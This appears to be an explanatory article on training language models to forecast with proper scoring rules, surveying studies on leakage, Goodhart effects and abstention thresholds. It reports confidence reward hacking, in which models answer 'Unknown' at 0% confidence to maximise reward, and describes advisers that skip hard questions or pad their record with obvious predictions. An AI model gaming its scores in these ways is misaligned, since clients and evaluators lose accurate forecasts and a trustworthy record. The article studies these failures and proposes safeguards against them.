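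The amount of computing also varied, because the model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote more than seven times as much per forecast as the one trained with the spherical score, over the same number of training steps. The experiment used a single starting model and a single set of training settings for all the rules. It gives good evidence that training on a proper score can improve forecasts on similar questions, but it doesn't establish which rule is best.

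### Rewards on several dates

Turtel and colleagues gave the model its evidence and asked for a forecast on one date. Ye and colleagues trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to do its own news searches and to forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. They used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with 3 to 10 forecast dates each. Their system, AlphaBet, scores every forecast against the final outcome and trains the model to maximize the total score.

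The program avoids some of the timing problems in human tournaments. It compares each forecast only with others for the same question and date, so a late forecast gets no credit for being made when the question was easier. It also adds the scores up, so an early forecast has the same weight in the total however long the question stays open. This avoids the incentive to exaggerate the chance of events that could end a question early.

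Event selection could still introduce bias. Ye and colleagues kept only events with at least three forecast dates. If the number of dates depended on when the event actually ended, this rule would have removed some events that happened quickly.

They tested AlphaBet on 230 other events, which closed between March and May 2026. Many events had more than two possible answers, so the scores sum the squared errors over all the answers and aren't comparable with the other Brier scores given here. The untrained model scored 0.731, a version trained on one date per event scored 0.668, and the version trained on several dates scored 0.626. The advantage of training on several dates rather than one was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead but only 0.017 in the last three days.

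The version that used several dates was trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date, nearly four times as many as the other version, although both had the same number of training updates. The extra variety may explain some of its advantage. A fairer test would compare it with a model trained on one date for each of 3,965 different events. The several-date version's log score was still 0.40 worse than the crowd's on the same dates, so a model that copied the market price would have easily beaten it.

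Ye and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from better use of the evidence. They collected the articles found by AlphaBet and by the untrained model, and asked several models to forecast from each collection. Scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles. When both models read the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06.

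The trained model also did better without reading any articles, scoring 0.765 compared with the untrained model's 0.801. Giving every possible answer an equal probability scored 0.771. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to be less confident when it had no evidence, which is useful in an adviser but is different from foreseeing particular events.

A version of AlphaBet that kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next did slightly worse. Ye and colleagues suggest this was because training rewarded each date's forecast separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

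### What a model can learn besides foresight

A model can score well in training because the answer has leaked into its evidence. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to dates before October 2024, when the committee announced the award. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. In training, an answer that relied on such a page would score higher than the rest of its group. The model could then learn to look for similar pages, which would not help it forecast events that have not happened yet.

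Some leaks are harder to filter out. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if all the pages were old, the search engine probably ranked them using later information.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish outcomes leaked through the evidence from outcomes the model may have read about in its original training data. Ye and colleagues guarded against both by using a model released before any of their training events took place and restricting its searches to an archive of dated news articles.

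Training on forecasts can create new leaks. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then gets a question about who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model always knows what happened just before each question, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

Models can also learn patterns in how the questions were written. Question writers who work from news articles tend to include details that nobody would have thought of beforehand. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective. Such a detail suggests that the event happened, unless the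 writers have added similar questions with the opposite answer, as the makers of that dataset did.

Another regularity is the share of questions that resolve Yes, which was 27% in Turtel and colleagues' training set. The untrained model gave too many high probabilities, and correcting bias accounted for about 60% of the estimated improvement under both the log and the Brier reward. This correction also helped on the test questions, 28.5% of which resolved Yes, but it could hurt on a client's questions. If a model gives a 27% forecast on a question whose true probability is 50%, its expected Brier score is 0.053 worse than if it had given 50%.

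Incorrect resolutions can also teach a model the wrong probabilities. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, events with a true probability of 1% are recorded as Yes about 5.9% of the time. A model trained on those answers gets its best expected score by forecasting 5.9%, which would give someone preparing for a disaster a risk estimate about six times too high.

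The reasoning a model writes may also have little to do with its forecast. Turtel and colleagues rewarded only the final probability. Suppose a model forecasts 20% in two answers, one after carefully reviewing past cases and the other after quoting an irrelevant remark by a minister. Both answers get the same reward, so training makes both pieces of reasoning more likely if, for example, the question resolves No and 20% scored better than the group's average, and makes both less likely if 20% scored worse.

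Bereket and Leskovec note that their calibrated forecasts don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty, and Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation may not support its conclusion. A model that has seen a leaked answer could learn to write a plausible argument for it, although none of these experiments tested for that. Clients should therefore check an explanation's facts and arguments separately, even when the model has an excellent score.

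### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can become less informative under Goodhart's law in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure and a goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In forecasting, the measure includes luck, so people chosen for their high scores tend to be lucky as well as skilled. Metaculus observed this when lucky forecasters with very short records topped its first ranking by average peer score. A developer who publishes only the highest-scoring of many models also selects partly for luck.

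In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a measure and the goal changes at extreme values. Among ordinary forecasters, those with better scores probably give better advice, because they know more. A heavily trained model may already have learned most of what it can from its evidence, so that any further gain in score comes from leaks or patterns in the questions and no longer means better advice. This is conjecture, and neither Turtel and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested for it.

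Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Forecasting platforms might have the same problem, though this is conjecture. Good forecasters tend to answer more questions, but rewarding the number of answers might increase it without improving skill.

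In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. People have done this in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning instead of making each one as accurate as possible. The experiments described here don't establish that a trained forecasting model games its score deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it tested too weak for adversarial strategies but warned that later ones might not be. That judgment is four years old and concerned much less capable systems.

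El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which of the two occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If a model's score overstates its usefulness by a similar amount on every question, more training may stop helping. Harm is more likely if the score is nearly right on most questions and badly wrong on a few, such as those about rare disasters.

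### When a good score doesn't mean good advice

One criticism of these training scores is that they are inaccurate on the training questions themselves. A leaked article gives a model credit for predicting something it only read, and a question resolved incorrectly rewards the wrong forecast. Better data would fix both problems.

The other criticism is that a model's score on one set of questions may predict little about the quality of its advice on different ones. This can be true even if every question is free of leaks and has the correct answer, and the score accurately measures skill on that set. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on questions that came with news and resolved within 90 days. A client may want to know whether to build a factory, which depends on events years away and on what competitors do if the factory opens.

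Clients also ask questions for different reasons than question writers do. Someone who turns news into forecasting questions may ask about many companies that are in no real danger. A manufacturer probably asks whether a supplier will go bankrupt because the supplier has started paying its bills late. A model could learn, correctly, that most alarming questions in its training set resolve No, and then give the manufacturer too low a probability of bankruptcy.

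All of Turtel and colleagues' training questions date from the same 19 months, and many may depend on the same few events, such as the 2024 American election. A model might learn how often one government carries out its threats and then apply that rate to the next government. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods.

In 2025, Paleka and colleagues saw little evidence that good results on forecasting benchmarks carry over to forecasting in general. Ye and colleagues have since provided a little evidence that they do. AlphaBet also improved on a second benchmark, FutureX, where its score fell from 0.612 to 0.528 (lower is better). But the events came from the same three months as those in the main test, and the model used the same news archive, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would do on distant or unusual questions.

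The two criticisms need different tests. To check for corruption, a developer can give the model new questions of the same kind before anyone knows the answers, as in a live tournament. If its score gets much worse, leaks or faulty resolutions probably inflated the training results. If the model does as well as before, the developer still has to try it on the questions clients ask, and wait for those to resolve.

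## When a trained adviser can abstain or choose its questions

Developers who train forecasting models usually choose the events, and the model supplies only a probability. An adviser working for a client has more choices. If the client asks who will run the country's AI regulator next year, the adviser chooses which name to give and how confident to sound. It might also decline to answer or suggest a different question. When these choices affect the reward, training can make a model avoid hard questions, much as a leaderboard of average Brier scores can tempt people to skip them.

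### How a wrong answer can earn a better reward

Suppose a model answers a question and also states its confidence c, the probability that its answer is right. The developer uses the negative of the Brier score as the only reward, so a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is

**−c(1 − c)² − (1 − c)c² = −c(1 − c).**

This is the uncertainty term q(1 − q) with a minus sign. It ranges from −0.25 at worst, when the answer has an even chance of being right, to 0 at best, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model often can't give an answer that is certain to be right, but it can always score 0 by answering "Unknown", or writing nonsense, with a confidence of 0%.

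This can happen without the model planning it. Suppose its best guess has a 40% chance of being right. A guess stated with 40% confidence scores −0.36 if it is right and −0.16 if it is wrong, while "Unknown" with 0% confidence always scores 0. Training reinforces answers with above-average rewards, so it favours "Unknown" whenever that answer appears among such guesses. The model can end up perfectly calibrated but useless because it answers "Unknown" to every question.

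In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and report producing it in small language models. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on two sets of maths questions and two sets of questions about supplied texts. When the Brier score or the log score was the only reward, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets, even on the easy questions in one of the maths sets, where a model rewarded only for right answers got 95% right.

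### Adding a reward for being right

A developer can fix the Brier reward by adding 1 for every right answer, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does. The expected reward is then c − c(1 − c) = c², which always rises with c, the chance of being right.

However, the repair depends on the weights. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to improve calibration, the expected reward becomes c − 2c(1 − c) = 2c² − c, which is negative whenever c is below 50%.

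| Chance that the best answer is right | Brier reward only | 1 if right, plus Brier reward | 1 if right, plus doubled Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | −0.21 | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | +0.49 | +0.28 |
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.81 | +0.72 |

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0 in every column. With the doubled penalty, it scores better than an honest attempt on any question where the model has less than a 50% chance of being right.

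Tan and colleagues prove that a developer can check a proper reward for this problem at confidence close to zero, where a right answer must get at least as much reward as a wrong one. With the repaired reward, both get 0. With the doubled penalty, the right answer gets 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the reward fails. The check works because the slope of the best expected reward is the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and that difference never shrinks as confidence rises.

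Tan and colleagues tried the doubled penalty on a modified version of HotpotQA, in which a model answers questions from supplied texts. They removed two of the texts at random, so some questions lacked the facts needed to answer them. Accuracy was lower than that of a model rewarded only for right answers, falling from 0.63 to 0.53 on easy questions, from 0.43 to 0.23 on medium ones and from 0.21 to 0.10 on hard ones. The penalized model lost about a sixth of the right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, roughly as the formula predicts. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer might miss such selective failures if overall accuracy rose during training.

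The doubled penalty did almost no damage on ordinary HotpotQA or on the maths set BigMath, but on DeepMath, the other maths set, accuracy fell to zero. Perhaps a model learns to exploit the loophole more easily when it starts with less than an even chance of answering most questions correctly. That wouldn't explain why the penalty did so little damage on the hard BigMath questions, where accuracy was only 32%, and Tan and colleagues leave the matter open. One reward that passed the check, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, still cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 0.53 to 0.33.

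The log score needs more care than the Brier score. If a developer adds 1 for a right answer to the log score, an honest attempt earns a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a toy prediction task in which a model trained with this reward soon chose an invalid option, with 0% confidence, almost every time. Its calibration error and accuracy were both 0.00, while the model trained with the Brier score kept an accuracy of 34.4%. Tan and colleagues found that cutting the log score's weight to about 0.19 kept accuracy close to that of the model rewarded only for right answers.

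### Events that the model can't choose

These are all question-answering tasks, and they don't show that forecasting models give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a developer assigns a model the question "Will the Senate pass this bill by 30 June?" and scores its probability of Yes. The model can't make the event more predictable. A forecast of 0% here is a claim that the bill will fail, and it gets the worst possible Brier score if the bill passes.

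An influential adviser is a partial exception, because its forecast that a bill is hopeless may persuade a senator to drop the bill. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem that still needs methods.

The loophole can also return when the question asks for a name instead of a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gave a name and the probability that it was right. One of the rewards they compared was the repaired one, with an expected value of c². Under this reward, any guess with some chance of being right beats "Unknown" in theory, but the trained model still answered "Unknown", with a confidence close to zero, in about 40% of samples.

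Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the small reward for a right guess stated with low confidence, which gives the model little incentive to explore. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025. When they added 1 to the reward for a right answer, the expected reward became c² + c, where c is the chance of being right, so the same guess had an expected reward of 0.0525, 21 times as much. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Accuracy improved, and on 207 validation questions the Brier score was as good as before. They kept the plain Brier reward for Yes-or-No questions, where the model can't choose the event.

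Developers can also let the model give several answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a confidence. The reward was the number of correct diagnoses minus the average squared error of the confidences. Averaging over three diagnoses cuts the penalty on each to a third, so a diagnosis with a 10% chance of being correct adds 0.07 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 under the repaired reward.

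The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give a single diagnosis. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list might therefore suit a client preparing for several possible AI laws better than a client who can prepare for only one.

### Predictions that the adviser writes itself

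An adviser that writes its own predictions chooses the event as well as the probability. With a plain Brier reward, it could score well by giving a 0% chance to the European Parliament banning all computers by Friday. Adding 1 for each predicted event that happens wouldn't fix this, because the adviser could give a 99% chance to at least one company releasing an AI model next month and collect nearly the full reward.

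When someone else writes the question, rewarding a model for being right encourages it to work out the answer. If the model also writes the question, the same reward encourages it to predict the obvious. This is an inference from the formulas, and none of these experiments tests it. In Chandak and colleagues' work, other language models wrote the questions from news articles, so the forecaster could not pick easy ones.

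A developer could instead reward the adviser for improving on another model's forecast of the same prediction. Obvious predictions would then earn almost nothing, because the other model would also give them 99%. This proposal also needs testing, because the adviser might gain by writing predictions that the other model misunderstands, for instance by using obscure abbreviations.

An adviser can also make claims too vague to score, such as "AI regulation will tighten considerably next year". Xu and colleagues exclude such commentary from their definition of forecasting.

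That standard keeps vague claims out of the score, but the record could still be misleading. An adviser could state its safe claims precisely and its doubtful ones vaguely, so that only the safe ones would be scored. An adviser should therefore have to give a precise forecast on each subject the client has asked about, and a vague reply should count as a missing forecast.

### Abstaining below a stated threshold

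A client may prefer no answer to a wrong one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most tests of language models give 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model always does best by guessing. They recommend a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

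**expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).**

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 90% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. At 75% the expected score is 0, the same as for abstaining, and at 60% it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

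Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions with stated confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. At 75% and 90%, where errors cost 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so a model that always declined would have scored higher.

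Kalai and colleagues also tried having each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. When the scoring deducted 1 point for each error and the question said so, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55. On the usual test, which counts only right answers, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who wants to lead an accuracy ranking has a reason not to use it. They changed only the instructions and didn't train the models on the penalties. Training on them might make the models better at judging when to abstain.

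Tan and colleagues show that rewards for stated confidence are closely related to these thresholds. Suppose the developer draws t at random after the model states its confidence. If t is below that confidence, the answer counts. Otherwise, the model gets 0, as if it had abstained. If the draw has probability density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely, the average reward is exactly the repaired Brier reward. An honest stated confidence therefore determines, in effect, whether the model answers at each threshold.

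*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains more directly for particular thresholds. It combines a reward for right answers, a Brier reward, and rewards for coverage at set risk tolerances. Coverage here is roughly the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. Removing the Brier reward had little effect and sometimes helped.

### Who should set the threshold

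Choosing the threshold means judging how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If the harm is L times the good, the threshold should be L/(1 + L). A ministry that would lose three times as much by preparing for the wrong AI law as it would gain by preparing for the right one should have a threshold of 75%. A newsletter that would lose only a third as much from an error as it would gain from a correct scoop should have a threshold of 25%. An adviser that is 60% sure which law will pass should therefore answer the newsletter but decline to name a law to the ministry.

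So the client, who bears the consequences, should set t. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A developer who sets one threshold for everyone will serve some clients badly, and may choose it to make the product look careful or knowledgeable.

The adviser should not set its own threshold. Under the penalty formula, it would do best with t = 0, because errors would carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent version that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that version, the adviser would do best to set t close to 1 and decline every question.

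Clients rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An adviser that reports its confidence avoids this problem, since the ministry and the newsletter can each compare a reported 60% with their own threshold. For a trained model, Chandak and colleagues similarly suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". The replacement happens after training, so a client could change the 10% threshold without retraining the model.

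Thresholds suit questions that ask for a single name or fact, but they can do harm when the client needs the probability of an event. If an adviser must answer Yes or No with t = 0.75, it will decline every question where its probability of Yes is between 25% and 75%, however much it knows. When the client needs a probability, an adviser should abstain only if its probability adds nothing to what the client already knows.

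### Safeguards for an adviser on AI progress and policy

Suppose a government office wants an adviser on AI progress and policy. It might ask any of 100 questions, such as whether parliament will pass a particular AI law this year or whether a named company will delay its next model. Half have a true probability of 10% and the other half 40%. The adviser knows these probabilities exactly.

| What the adviser does | Average Brier score on its own choice of predictions | Average on all 100 questions, with 50% for gaps |
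|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Declines the 50 harder ones | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| Answers all 100 and adds 100 obvious predictions at 99% | 0.087 | 0.165 |

If the adviser chooses which questions count, declining the harder ones or adding obvious ones makes it look almost twice as accurate. Neither tactic helps if the office scores the adviser on all 100 questions and records a forecast of 50% for each one it declined.

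ForecastBench combines several of these rules for general forecasting, but a full set of safeguards for an adviser that can also propose questions is still only a proposal. The office would need a pool of questions that neither the adviser nor its developer controls. It could score the whole pool, or draw questions at random if resolving them all would cost too much. If it drew them after the adviser had answered, the developer couldn't know in advance which ones would count. A random draw prevents the adviser from picking easy questions, but the result is only as relevant as the questions in the pool.

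If all forecasts are due at the same time, such as noon on the first of each month, the adviser cannot wait for news on the difficult questions. The office would still have to let the adviser update its advice afterwards.

If the default forecast for an unanswered question is b and the adviser believes the probability is p, answering honestly improves its expected Brier score by (b − p)². Declining therefore never improves the expected score, and makes no difference to it when p equals b. The office has to fix b before the adviser decides whether to answer.

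An adviser can still admit ignorance even with the default. The office could ask for a probability on every question but let the adviser mark forecasts the client shouldn't rely on. Later, the office could check whether the marked forecasts improved less on the default than the others did. If they improved on it just as much, the adviser was probably avoiding uncertain questions rather than questions it knew little about. The studies of abstention training described here don't test this.

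Hidden questions protect against a different problem. Training the adviser on the pool, or repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score there, may teach it the question writers' habits. Chandak and colleagues took their final test questions from different news outlets than their training questions and didn't look at the results until they had finished developing the model. The office would need a new hidden set for each release, because a developer could otherwise test many versions on the old one and keep the best.

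The office should still let the adviser suggest questions, because it may notice a risk that nobody has asked about. An outside editor could rewrite the useful suggestions and add them to a separate list that doesn't affect the adviser's score. If the office rewarded good suggestions, it could judge their usefulness before the events resolved. The adviser would then have no incentive to suggest near-certain events, although it might learn to write questions that only sound important.

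### What is easier with models, and who still selects

Unlike a human specialist, a model can answer hundreds of questions at once, because many copies can run in parallel. Simple forecasts cost very little, though an agent that searches and reads for each question costs more. Xu and colleagues cite a small audit in which none of eight papers on forecasting agents reported the cost of running them, so the cost of answering every question is hard to estimate.

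An organiser can also ask a model extra questions just to test whether its forecasts are consistent. For example, its probability that a country will pass an AI law by 2027 shouldn't exceed its probability that the country will do so by 2028. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes 1,000 generated questions with deadlines up to 2028, and organisers can check the answers to such questions against each other immediately. Chandak and colleagues' training improved their model by 44% on one measure of consistency and 19% on another. These checks give a client some evidence about long-range advice years before the events resolve, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

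Models can also produce the question pool. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used a system of web research agents to write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Stronger models got better Brier scores (0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), which suggests the questions measure forecasting ability. An office could use such a system to maintain a question pool independently of its adviser, but a 5% error rate would be a problem for questions about rare disasters.

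Somebody still has to decide what the system asks about and which questions to keep. Chandak and colleagues kept only 7% of the 745,000 training questions their system generated. For the test, they reduced 1,000 questions to 302, partly by removing those that another model couldn't answer even with web search. This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it may also remove questions whose outcomes are disputed. For instance, whether a company kept a voluntary safety promise may be hard to establish but important to a regulator.

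Developers also choose which version of an adviser to sell and which results to advertise. Paleka and colleagues suggest using larger sets of generated questions to reduce the risk that developers pick a model because of one lucky bet on correlated questions. They add that this would only partly help, because an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic would affect almost every question that matters.
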